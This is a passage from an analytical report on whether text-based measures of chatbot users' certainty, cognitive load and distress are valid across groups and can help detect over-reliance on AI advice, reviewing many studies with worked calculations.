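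(0.30 × 0.12) ÷ (0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.08) = 0.39

The message raises the probability of approval seeking from 30 to 39 per cent. An operator who treated it as a sign of approval seeking would therefore be wrong most of the time, and one who treated it as proof of careful checking would be wrong in 39 per cent of cases.

### Questions and commands

Many prompts, such as "How long do we keep donation records?" and "Make it shorter", make no claim for the writer to be certain of. Pei and Jurgens had their annotators exclude text that was clearly not a scientific finding, and the eyewitnesses were all describing their confidence in a choice they had just made, so neither study can show how its model would handle a question or a command.

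Word lists still return a score for such prompts. Chen's list includes "could" and "risk" as hedges, so "Could you explain the risk?" contains two, even if the user is just being polite and asking about a risk. The Certainty Lexicon's default score of 4.5 for messages that match nothing can also hide uncertainty when an operator averages over a conversation. If a user sends eight questions and commands that match nothing and two messages that score 0.7, the average is (8 × 4.5 + 2 × 0.7) ÷ 10 = 3.74. That is close to neutral, although the user sounded very unsure every time they mentioned their confidence. It would be better to leave unmatched messages out of the average and report how many there were.

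A command can also take a claim for granted. "Add the three-year rule to the handbook" shows that the treasurer is acting on the answer, even though it contains no booster and no explicit claim about the law. An LLM could list what each prompt takes for granted. That list might be more useful to an operator than a certainty score, though it would not show how sure the treasurer was.

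## Measuring cognitive load from language

People have everyday words for being worried or sure, but they seldom mention how full their working memory is. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of cognitive load in language, such as longer sentences or more self-corrections. To test whether a sign works, they need another way to measure the person's load.

### Establishing load without language

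Kosch and colleagues note that researchers who study how people use computers have no agreed definition of cognitive workload and no gold standard for measuring it. Darejeh and colleagues reviewed software tests in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (2026) and found that the most common methods were performance measures (19 per cent), the NASA-TLX questionnaire (12 per cent) and eye fixations (11 per cent).

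Experimenters often set the load by giving people an easy or a hard version of a task. They then need a manipulation check, which is separate evidence that the hard version was more demanding. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) compared simple and complex dialogues with a chatbot, and ratings of mental demand were 0.85 standard deviations higher for the complex ones. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a random rating of a complex dialogue would exceed a random rating of a simple one about 73 per cent of the time. The effect is large, but some people in the complex condition still felt less loaded than some in the simple one, and a language score that identified the condition perfectly would misjudge their load.

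A second task can also raise the load. People who have to remember a series of digits while solving a puzzle have less working memory left for the puzzle. A second task can also be used to measure the load. If someone is slow to press a button when a light comes on, the main task is probably taking up most of their attention.

The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) asks people to rate, among other things, how mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating a task was. Physiological measures don't rely on people's answers. *Robust Multimodal Cognitive Load Measurement* (Chen, 2013) describes an experiment in which 12 male postgraduates did sums at seven levels of difficulty while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded electrical activity from their scalps. A program used the recordings to tell the levels apart with up to 96 per cent accuracy. In another experiment, 15 people did sums with emotional pictures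 in the background. Their pupils widened when the sums got harder, but also when the pictures were more arousing, so wide pupils don't necessarily mean that someone's working memory is full.

The criteria can disagree. Two people may get the same sum right, one easily and the other with great effort, and only the second would report a high load or respond slowly to the light. Questionnaires also usually come after the task, and repeating them during the task interrupts people. A measure based on what people write anyway is appealing largely because it would avoid this problem.

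### The proposed signs

In *Symptoms of Cognitive Load in Interactions with a Dialogue System*, Lopes, Lohan and Hastie collected signs of load from earlier research on speech and applied them to conversations with a restaurant-finding system. They wanted spoken systems to hold back less urgent information when a user is overloaded, as people do for one another. The table lists the main signs researchers have proposed and the usual reasoning behind each.

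| Sign | Expected under high load | Reason | Difficulty with typed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Longer | A complex task gives people more to explain and coordinate | Users paste in text |
| Word variety | Lower | People have less capacity to search for a different word | Most prompts are too short to repeat many words |
| Pauses, repetitions, self-corrections | More | Planning what to say competes with the task for working memory | Users can fix a message before sending it |
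| Pronouns | More "we", less "I" | Teams share out difficult work | Most users are working alone |
| Cognitive-process words ("because", "but") | More | People who are working through a problem write about causes and distinctions | Some topics need these words anyway |

The opposite of the last prediction could easily be true. A person who is thinking hard may explain their reasoning, but an overloaded person may have no capacity left to explain anything.

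Pauses in a chat are also hard to interpret. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which idle time was an unreliable sign that a user needed help, because the user might be reading, planning or talking to a colleague.

Word variety has a problem of arithmetic. A common measure is the type–token ratio:

type–token ratio = different words ÷ all words

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. "Make it shorter" scores 3/3, or 1, while "Make it shorter and make it clearer" scores 5/7, or about 0.71, because "make" and "it" occur twice. Longer texts repeat more words, so the ratio falls as a text grows, even if the writer's load stays the same. If high load makes people say more, the added length will lower the ratio, and a researcher who reports both longer speech and lower variety may have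 counted one effect twice. Comparing samples of equal length solves this for interviews, but a three-word prompt is too short for that comparison.

### Bushfire teams

Fang Chen's report also summarises a study, conducted with Khawaja and Marcus, of 33 members of Australian bushfire management teams. The team members worked together in computerised control rooms in four states, on ten tasks that each lasted about five hours. The researchers compared how the team members communicated under low and high load.

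Under high cognitive load, the 33 team members spoke more, used longer sentences, expressed more disagreement, and used more plural pronouns and fewer singular ones. The summary describes the pronoun differences as significant, but it gives no effect sizes and mentions no test of whether these language patterns also indicate high load in new teams or new kinds of task. Members who handled the same fire also talked about the same events, so the group provides less independent evidence than 33 people working separately.

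A more complex fire gives the team more to talk about and also makes the task harder. The sentences may have grown longer because the team had more roads, crews and wind changes to mention, and they might have been just as long if everyone had found the work easy. Adding a second task, such as remembering digits, could separate the two explanations because it raises the load without changing the fire.

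In a later, more controlled laboratory experiment, Khawaja and colleagues also found that language patterns differed significantly with task complexity. The group's earlier work had found that people used a greater variety of words when speaking during a low-load task. These results make it more likely that load affects speech in some way, but building a monitor for typed prompts requires knowing which signs also appear in typing.

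The pronoun patterns probably don't carry over to conversations with a chatbot. The researchers explain the extra plural pronouns by saying that people coordinate more during complex work, and a person alone with a chatbot has no team to coordinate with. When the charity treasurer types "how long do we keep our records?", "we" refers to the charity. The use of singular pronouns may even change in the opposite direction. The bushfire teams used fewer of them under high load, whereas people in the Dutch typing study used "I" more when they felt stressed. Stress and load are different states, but a hard task can cause both.

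### Chat transcripts

No published experiment seems to have varied chatbot users' cognitive load and tested whether a score based on their short typed prompts rose and fell with it. An operator who uses such a score today is relying mainly on results from speech.

The study by Lepine and colleagues has the setting closest to this report's topic. They asked 34 finance professionals to value a company with help from GPT-4o, and estimated their cognitive load from the chat transcripts. Cognitive load theory distinguishes **intrinsic load**, which comes from the complexity of the task, from **extraneous load**, which comes from how information is presented. The team divided the valuation into subtasks and built a map of financial concepts. The extraneous load score depended partly on how far apart a message's concepts were on this map and on how well the message fitted the conversation so far.

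The analysis covered 1,178 participant-subtask pairs, about 35 per person. Higher extraneous load scores were associated with lower-quality work (a coefficient of −0.47 to −0.49), about three times as strongly as intrinsic load scores were (−0.15). The association between extraneous load and lower quality was stronger for less experienced professionals. Of the behaviours examined, GPT-4o switching the conversation to another task most strongly predicted a decline in quality.

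These results suggest that disorganised conversations go with worse work, which a company would want to know, but they don't establish that the score measures cognitive load. A jumbled conversation can lead to a poor report because the useful parts are hard to find afterwards. The program also scored GPT-4o's responses for load, so a high score means the text is probably hard to follow, whatever state its writer was in. Lepine and colleagues say the scores are theory-based proxies and should not be read as direct measurements of what people felt or what their brains were doing.

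They also found that extraneous load persisted from one turn to the next. Some of that persistence may come from the calculation, which blends in information from earlier turns. The load score in *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* also carries over most of its previous value, so a single confusing message will keep the score elevated for several turns even if the user recovered immediately.

Researchers can also ask an LLM to estimate cognitive load from a transcript. When Lepine and colleagues did this, the LLM's estimates correlated at 0.297 with their composite transcript score, so the two methods would often disagree about which conversations were the most demanding. Even a high correlation would have been limited evidence that either method measures cognitive load, since both used the same transcripts and neither measured working memory directly.

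A better test would have people do ordinary chatbot tasks while remembering two digits or seven. The tasks would be the same in both conditions, so a consistent difference in the prompts would have to come from the memory load. Researchers could develop a score for load using some of the people and tasks, then test it on the rest.

### What low and high load can mean

Even if a program could measure load perfectly, the operator would still have to work out why the load was high or low. The charity treasurer, who has again received the wrong retention period, could be in any of these situations.

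| Load | Reason | Would the treasurer catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Knows the rules well | Probably |
| Low | Is only asking for a shorter paragraph | Probably not |
| Low | Is leaving the thinking to the chatbot | Probably not |
| High | Is struggling with unfamiliar legal terms | Probably not |
| High | Is comparing the answer with the regulator's website | Probably |

Expertise lowers cognitive load because experts can treat several connected facts as a single unit. An accountant and a new volunteer may therefore need very different amounts of mental effort to ask the same question.

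The effects of these situations can cancel out. Suppose half of the low-load users are skilled and accept 10 per cent of wrong answers, while the other half leave the thinking to the chatbot and accept 70 per cent. Suppose also that half of the high-load users are checking carefully and accept 10 per cent, while the other half are struggling and accept 70 per cent. Low-load and high-load users then both accept 40 per cent on average, so load does not help predict over-reliance, even though over-reliance is very common in two of the four groups. With a different mix of users the score would help somewhat, but the operator would have to know the mix first.

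In the experiment with simple and complex chatbot dialogues, people with more accurate recall tended to report more mental demand, with a correlation of 0.13. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* treats this as evidence that the questionnaire is valid. It may also mean that people who paid closer attention found the dialogue more tiring and remembered it better, in which case high load was a good sign.

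### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

The most widely discussed study of AI use and mental effort has the same problem with low load. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded the EEG of 54 people while they wrote essays. For three sessions, one group of 18 used an LLM, another used a search engine and the third had no tools. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the LLM wrote without help and those who had written unaided used the LLM.

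The team measured connectivity, or how closely signals from different points on the scalp are related. It was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the LLM group. LLM users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them accurately. When they wrote unaided in the fourth session, their connectivity was reduced in the alpha and beta frequency bands, which the team interpreted as under-engagement.

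The language analysis found that essays within each group resembled one another in the names they mentioned, their word sequences and their topics. This is weak evidence about cognitive load. An LLM may have supplied some of the wording in one group, so the similarity could reflect which tool people used rather than how hard they thought. To support a text-based monitor, the study would have to show that the language of a person's own messages changes with their EEG. The paper's abstract reports no such relationship, and the study analyzed finished essays, whereas a monitor would have to work from prompts.

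Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in a commentary on the paper that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Many researchers accept a less strict 80 per cent, which would take roughly 100 participants. With 54, the chance is only about 50 per cent on the same assumptions. Some comparisons by essay topic used two to four essays per group.

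Their objections to the EEG analysis are more serious. The team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how it chose them or corrected for their number. It counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few significant connections did not necessarily have weak activity overall. By this count, the LLM group had more beta-band connections than the unaided group, which doesn't fit a simple decline in engagement. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

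Stanković and colleagues also point out that the search group quoted its essays about as well as the unaided group, and treat this as evidence against the idea that handing work to a tool builds up a "cognitive debt". This argument is weaker than the commentary's others because the study is too small to establish or rule out many differences.

Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study by Kosmyna's team has problems in its underlying ideas about knowledge as well as technical weaknesses. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to write that LLMs make people "dumb" or "stop thinking". They also refer to the limitations listed in the paper and call for studies with other tasks and populations. The FAQ predates the commentary by Stanković and colleagues and does not answer its statistical objections.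 According to Refractor, the MIT Media Lab, where Kosmyna works, later stopped giving interviews about research that had not yet passed peer review or been formally published.

Even if the EEG results are reliable, they do not show why connectivity was lower. Stanković and colleagues suggest that shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation could explain it. Participants in the fourth session were also writing on prompts they had seen before, so practice may have made the task easier.

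But if the original interpretation is right and the LLM users did less of the thinking, an alarm for high load would have gone off least often in the group that left the most work to the AI. An alarm for low load would have flagged those users, but also anyone who knew the subject well enough to write the essay easily.

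## Whether the measures carry over to other populations, languages and kinds of writing

Much of the evidence so far comes from students, Facebook users and people who were talking about their own lives. An operator who applies the same scores to everyone who uses a chatbot assumes that a given level of distress, certainty or load produces the same average score, whoever is writing and whatever they are writing. Psychologists call this property **measurement invariance**. In a simple model, each group of writers has its own line:

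average score = a + b × state

Here a is the group's baseline and b is how much the score rises with each one-point rise in the state. Scores are comparable across groups only if a and b are the same in each group. Suppose an operator sets a distress alarm at a score of 6.

| Group | a | b | Distress (0–10) at which the alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | Never |

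Comparing each person with their own average would remove the difference between groups A and B, but it would not help with group C, whose scores contain no information about distress. The groups can also be kinds of writing, since one person may be in group A when writing a diary and in group C when asking for a recipe.

### Race and dialect

The relationship between some language markers and depression seems to differ between Black and White Americans. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied the status updates of 868 Facebook users who had filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, matching Black and White participants on age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use did not rise with depression.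 Use of these words varied about as much in both groups, so a lack of variation does not explain the result.

The team also trained models to predict depression from each group's language and tested them on people not in the training data. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and questionnaire scores.

| Model trained on | White users | Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
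| Black users' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

With 434 people in each group, the gap between correlations of 0.392 and 0.132 is too large to be due to chance. At 0.392, someone in the upper half of the model's scores has about a 63 per cent chance of being in the upper half for depression, compared with 54 per cent at 0.132. The usual remedy is to train the model on the group for which it predicts depression poorly. This made no difference here, although a much larger sample might help. Models based on embeddings did no better for Black users (0.104 and 0.058).

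Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not examine. The first explanation fits poorly with one of their own results. Of 23 clusters of negative words that went with depression in the whole sample, only five, including worthlessness and self-criticism, differed significantly between the groups. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting may be responsible. Facebook posts are public, and people who already face prejudice have more reason to hide a mental illness there. They might write more openly to a chatbot, and newer language models might understand them better. De Freitas did not test either idea, but if people do write more openly to a chatbot, the link between language and depression depends on where people write as well as on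 who they are.

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared an embedding model with GPT-4o-mini on transcripts of clinical interviews. It used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of depressed people a model identifies and the share of other people it correctly clears, so chance is 0.5.

| Participants | Embedding model | GPT-4o-mini |
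|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The LLM did better for Black and Hispanic participants and worse for White ones, so the gap between Black and White participants changed direction and grew. Telling the LLM to treat everyone equally did not reliably narrow the racial gaps. Retraining the embedding model to reduce its errors for the group it served worst raised the Hispanic figure to 0.78, but the White figure fell to 0.65. These figures are uncertain because the sample included only nine depressed Black participants and three depressed Hispanic ones. Correctly identifying one more of those three would raise the Hispanic figure by about 0.17. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and a newer one could have smaller or different gaps.

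Dialect can also raise a group's baseline. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion models on tweets from Los Angeles, some of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among tweets in which annotators found no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, labelled 25 per cent of those in General American English as angry, compared with 60 per cent of those in AAVE. The rate was also more than twice as high in AAVE for GPT and for other models of SpanEmo's type.

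For the AAVE tweets, the standard was the judgement of three African American annotators who spoke the dialect. They generally reported more emotion than the other annotators did, so a reluctance to see anger probably doesn't explain the gap. The models' labels, like the other annotators', depended more heavily on profanity, which people often use in jokes and for emphasis. Dorn and colleagues compared the models with readers, not with the feelings of the people who tweeted. But a chatbot company that used such a model to look for frustrated users would get far more false alarms about AAVE speakers.

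### Regions

An alignment metric adds up scores over many people, but errors about individuals do not cancel out if a whole region has its own habits of speech. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, compared tweets from 1,208 US counties with Gallup's surveys of well-being and with health statistics. Some dictionary scores were correlated with well-being and health in the wrong direction. Counties whose tweets scored higher on LIWC's positive emotion category tended to have more people in poor health (a correlation of 0.37) and higher mortality (0.26). LabMT, a list of words that people had rated for happiness, gave similar results.

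Models trained on the survey results did much better, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 in counties held out of training. A version that used only LIWC's categories, but learned how much weight to give each, reached 0.46 to 0.58. The word counts therefore contained plenty of information about well-being, but it was a mistake to assume that a category called "positive emotion" measures how well people are doing.

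Such a model may partly learn how rich or educated a county is. The team checked for this, and language still improved on predictions from income and education for happiness, worry and sadness. Within a county, happier people may well use more positive words than their neighbours, but the county results don't show whether they do. A company that compares its users in Texas and Vermont is comparing regions, though, so it would need to check that the region with the higher score actually has more of what the score is meant to measure.

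### Platforms

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression on one social media platform and tested them on others. They found a "substantial loss" in performance, as well as confounding factors that can make a classifier look better than it is. The problem can also arise within one platform. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, point out that three Reddit datasets differ in the forums they cover, the period they span and how researchers decided who was depressed. A model can learn these peculiarities of a dataset instead of signs of depression.

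In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) measured the loss in performance across platforms. They trained language models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress.

| Test data | AUC | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 0.983–0.987 | 118 |
| Reddit | 0.637–0.685 | 14 |
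| Twitter | 0.596–0.611 | 19 |

The models also assigned high probabilities to their wrong answers. One of them, BERT, classified 46 per cent of the tweets correctly but gave its choices an average probability of about 97 per cent. Rescaling the probabilities with a few hundred labelled posts from the new platform removed most of this overconfidence but left the AUC almost unchanged. Training the models further on the same posts raised the AUC by 0.216 on average.

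These figures overstate the effect of changing platforms, because the meaning of the labels changed too. Pall and Yadav converted the emotion labels in the Reddit and Twitter collections, so that an angry comment counted as "stress" and a sad one as "depression". A model that correctly judged a sad person not to be depressed could therefore be scored as wrong. The extra training also taught the models the new labels, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. The difference in length still matters, because a typical prompt is much closer in length to a tweet than to a post of 118 words.

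The fairest way to compare platforms is to study the same people on both. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, collected Facebook posts and text messages from 120 Americans and applied models trained on Facebook to both. Depression estimates from a model based on words correlated with self-reports at 0.36 on Facebook and 0.29 in text messages, while those from a model based on embeddings correlated at 0.25 and 0.08. For stress, the correlations were similar on the two platforms (0.21 and 0.18 with words, 0.21 and 0.23 with embeddings).

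None of these differences was statistically significant, and the team concludes that Facebook models can be used on text messages. This conclusion is too optimistic for depression. With 120 people, a correlation of 0.25 has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so the study could easily have missed a real drop. Participants had also written less in text messages than on Facebook (a median of 3,607 words against 12,800), which may have caused some of the observed drop.

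A correlation also cannot show whether the baseline has changed. If everyone's depression score rose by two points when they switched from posting on Facebook to texting, the correlation would stay the same, but many more people would cross a fixed threshold. One reason to expect such a shift is that contractions such as "I'm" and "haven't" strongly influenced the depression estimates from text messages, while "family" and "sick" mattered more on Facebook.

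Basing a model's predictions on recognised symptoms may help it work on new data. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022), models constrained to use the symptoms in a depression questionnaire transferred between datasets better than an unconstrained language model. But few people mention their sleep or appetite when they ask an AI for help with a routine task such as editing a spreadsheet, so ordinary prompts may often contain no symptoms for this approach to detect.

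### Languages and ages

A translated word list is a new measure that needs its own validation. Words rarely correspond one to one across languages (the German *ganz*, for example, is ambiguous), and a translated list can have gaps, as the Chinese version of LIWC did.

LLM raters need no translated list, but their ratings can still shift with the language. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B sort social media posts into four levels of depression, once in English and once in Chinese translation. Overall accuracy was similar, at 45 per cent in English and 43 per cent in Chinese for GPT-4o, and 45 and 42 per cent for Qwen3, but both models underestimated depression more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated it in 43 posts only when they were in Chinese and in 11 only when they were in English. For Qwen3, the numbers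 were 46 and 17. The shift was largest for moderate and severe cases.

Distress scores fell when Xu and Hu translated both the posts and the scoring instructions from English into Chinese, but it is unclear which translation caused the drop. If a company expanded into a Chinese-speaking market, its average score could fall in the same way even if the new users were just as distressed as the old ones. The company could try keeping its scoring instructions in English for messages in every language. The study also didn't test posts originally written in Chinese. People writing in Chinese may describe distress differently, for example by mentioning bodily symptoms more often.

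Second-language writing is a particular problem for measures of certainty. Suppose the charity treasurer is writing in a third language and types "this number is wrong" because "I'm not entirely sure that's right" takes more grammar. The message would score as certain even if the treasurer had doubts. The treasurer's sentences may also be short and repetitive because their vocabulary is limited, and some proposed measures treat repetition as a sign of high load. Using the treasurer's own earlier messages as the baseline would help, as long as they always write in the same language.

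Older people are also underrepresented in this research, since many of the participants are students. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* studied young adults and calls for tests on middle-aged and older people, who differ in their emotional lives and have lower rates of depression. The link between depression and language also depended on the topic, appearing in people's stories about bad events but not in their stories about good ones.

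### Prompts as a kind of writing

Text messages are probably the closest of these genres to chatbot prompts, which consist largely of requests. The 120 Americans used Facebook to share leisure activities and pleasant feelings, and text messages to get things done. Their text messages contained more words such as "can", "want" and "would" than their Facebook posts, and LIWC counts these words towards its cognitive processes score. A person who goes from posting holiday photos to making requests can therefore appear to be thinking harder even if their cognitive load hasn't changed.

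But text messages go to people the writer knows, and they seldom contain contracts, computer code or fiction. Fiction is a particular problem because its emotions are vivid and belong to a character. Users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, donated conversations for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Its supplement describes one conversation in which the user and the chatbot play a prince and a goblin girl who have swapped bodies, and another in which the user plays a magician who reanimates corpses. A distress score for either conversation would mostly reflect the plot.

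Even a summary of a conversation can leave it unclear whether a feeling is real. The researchers had one LLM summarise each conversation and another sort the summaries into topics. Under "emotional and social support", their example is a user who wants help from "a wise and experienced being" to carry on their legacy and find their role in an ongoing conflict. This could describe a person with family troubles or a scene from a fantasy war. Human annotators who saw six summaries, five from one topic and one from another, picked out the odd one 93 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the topics are coherent, but it does not test whether the feelings in them were the user's own.

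An LLM rater could first decide whether each message is in the user's own voice and score only those that are. The operator would have to validate these decisions too, ideally by asking users. The operator should also report what share of messages was scored, because on a role-play app the scored messages may be few and unusual.

### Text written by AI

People increasingly send chatbots text that an AI wrote. They paste back an earlier answer to have it shortened, or ask for comments on an email that another assistant drafted. If w is the share of AI-written words in a message, a dictionary score becomes

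score = (1 − w) × user's rate + w × AI's rate

Suppose anxiety words make up 3 per cent of the treasurer's own words and 0.5 per cent of an AI's, and that the AI wrote 60 per cent of the message. The score is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 per cent, half the treasurer's own rate. If the treasurer calms down and their own rate drops by 2 points to 1 per cent, the score drops by only 0.8 points, to 0.7 per cent. The AI's words therefore lower the score and make it less than half as sensitive to the treasurer's mood. If pasting in AI drafts became more common across a user base, it would look like a gradual fall in anxiety.

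Pasted chatbot text is a bigger problem when the score is used to judge the chatbot that wrote it. If a company releases a new model that hedges less, and users paste its answers into their messages as before, those messages will contain fewer hedges. The company's dashboard would then show users becoming more certain, even though the change came from the new model's prose style.

A company can find and remove passages from users' writing that match its own chatbot's replies, since it has both sides of the conversation. It has no record of text from a competitor's assistant, or of a sentence that the user wrote and an AI then polished. Much of the validation research used data from years before ChatGPT, so this problem could not have affected it. The Los Angeles tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and the county surveys from 2009 to 2015.

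### Who enters a validation sample

Researchers can check a score only on people who agree to take part, and those people differ from everyone else. In the Character.AI study, 237 of the survey participants donated their chat histories. In a regression comparing them with the other participants, people who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots were more likely to donate, and so were people with lower well-being. Single participants had about 1.5 times the odds of donating, other things being equal. According to the supplement's text, donors used the app more intensively, but the regression table and its caption show the opposite.

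The researchers tried to correct for these differences with a Heckman model, which estimates who donates and adjusts the other results accordingly. The donation equation included gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used the app, but left out disclosure and well-being. The method can allow for unmeasured differences, but only under assumptions that are hard to check. Participants could also remove sensitive passages before donating, and those may be the most important passages for measuring distress.

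Greater disclosure among donors is likely to make a text-based measure look more accurate than it would be among users in general. Suppose a monitor catches 50 per cent of distressed people who write openly about themselves and 10 per cent of those who don't. If 80 per cent of the distressed people in the validation sample are open, it catches 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 per cent of them. If only 30 per cent of distressed users in general are open, it catches 22 per cent. The usual correction for base rates assumes that a monitor catches the same share of cases everywhere, so it would not account for any of this drop.

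Questionnaires can skew a sample in other ways. The users who completed one for the Ash study were, in the researchers' words, "neither a majority nor a random subset". Tieleman and colleagues also cite research in which people who were more depressed at the start dropped out earlier, and those who did not improve stopped answering sooner than those who did. A validation study that follows people for months could therefore lose the users whose distress persists. Studies that rely on donated chats may instead include too many people with low well-being.

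Minimum word counts also exclude people. The comparison of Facebook and text messages required at least 500 words from each participant. Someone who asks a chatbot one medical question a year and follows a wrong answer would never write enough to be included.

A chatbot company can deal with selection bias better than outside researchers can, because it has messages both from users who answer its questionnaire and from those who don't. It could invite users at random, compare the two groups' topics, message lengths and scores, and give more weight to respondents who resemble the non-respondents. Weighting cannot correct for differences that don't show in the messages, such as distress in someone who writes only about spreadsheets.

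## Whether mental-state scores track over-reliance

Even accurate measurements of users' load, certainty and distress would help to catch over-reliance only if how often people accept wrong advice varies with these states. Experimenters can test this without analysing any language by changing or measuring people's state, giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice.

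### Cognitive load

Load could increase or decrease reliance. An overloaded person may accept an answer because checking it takes effort they can't spare, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. But taking in advice also requires effort, so an overloaded person may ignore it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gathers evidence for the second effect. In a study of radiologists by Lebovitz and colleagues, staff in two of three departments found an AI's recommendations so demanding that they stopped using them. Clinicians who receive large numbers of computerised recommendations also accept a smaller share of them.

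Research on task difficulty is similarly divided. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people without expertise tend to rely more on AI as tasks become more complex. But Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, cite an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people's work contained less AI-generated text when the tasks required more advanced thinking. This may be because a hard task makes a ready-made answer more appealing, unless the answer is itself hard to understand or check. A load score doesn't show whether the task or the answer is tiring the user.

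*Unveiling users' algorithm trust* reports the experiment closest to this question. In it, 51 college students estimated weights with advice from an algorithm, under different levels of cognitive load and time pressure. Cognitive load had no significant effect on how much advice they adopted, although an experiment this small could have missed a moderate effect. Under time pressure, the students relied more on the algorithm in their choices but afterwards rated their trust in it lower. A monitor that scored what these students said about the algorithm would have shown reliance falling when it had risen.

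Three papers on pathologists also examine time pressure, which probably increases load. They may describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), wrong AI advice led participants to overturn a correct judgement 38 times, and AI advice led them to correct a mistaken one 29 times. When they gave in to wrong advice, their answers moved closer to it under time pressure (average alignment was 0.65, versus 0.58 without pressure). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a significant increase in dependence on AI advice in general. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants gave in to wrong advice in about 7 per cent of cases, and time pressure did not change how often this happened. Under time pressure, then, these mistakes were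 somewhat larger but about as frequent.

The timing of the pressure may matter too. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found a marginal increase in over-reliance when rushed participants saw the AI's advice after making their own decision. It also cites a study in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the AI less, presumably because changing an answer takes time.

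*Guided By AI* (2024) does not clearly show that difficulty increases over-reliance. People exploring data with AI suggestions used 57 per cent of them on a hard task and 50 per cent on an easy one, but difficulty explained only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in use. On the hard task, 2.97 per cent of the suggestions they accepted were irrelevant, compared with 1.45 per cent on the easy one. But the AI was also less accurate on the hard task. If it made twice as many irrelevant suggestions there, equally careful users would accept about twice as many. The right comparison is the share of the AI's irrelevant suggestions that users accepted on each task.

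Motivation may matter more than load, and a load score doesn't measure what a user stands to lose. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes three experiments on whether people follow faulty AI answers. Time limits generally made people less accurate, but they still relied heavily on the AI. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. With the bonus and feedback, the share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

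*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026) describes a trial, registered in August, that is better designed to distinguish people who accept more wrong advice under cognitive load from those who accept more advice of every kind. Each participant completes eight tasks that vary in difficulty and in whether the AI's recommendation is correct.

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

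*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites earlier research suggesting that people who are less sure of their own judgement follow AI more closely. A charity treasurer who writes "I know nothing about charity law" may therefore be more likely than an accountant to accept a wrong answer.

But the treasurer also has more to gain from the AI's correct answers. Suppose the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the treasurer alone would be right 50 per cent of the time. If the treasurer accepts 90 per cent of the AI's answers, regardless of whether they are right, the treasurer is right in 0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 50 = 90.5 per cent of cases. If the treasurer accepts only 60 per cent, the figure is 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 50 = 77 per cent. The over-reliance rate drops from 90 to 60 per cent, but the treasurer makes more than twice as many mistakes. An operator who discouraged unsure users from relying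 on the AI could easily harm them.

Trust in the AI is a more obvious warning sign, and PsyPost reports that people with high trust in AI were more vulnerable to its faulty answers. However, the students in the weight-estimation experiment expressed less trust in the algorithm after following it more under time pressure. People who generally trust AI may over-rely more, but a drop in one person's expressed trust does not mean they have started to check its answers.

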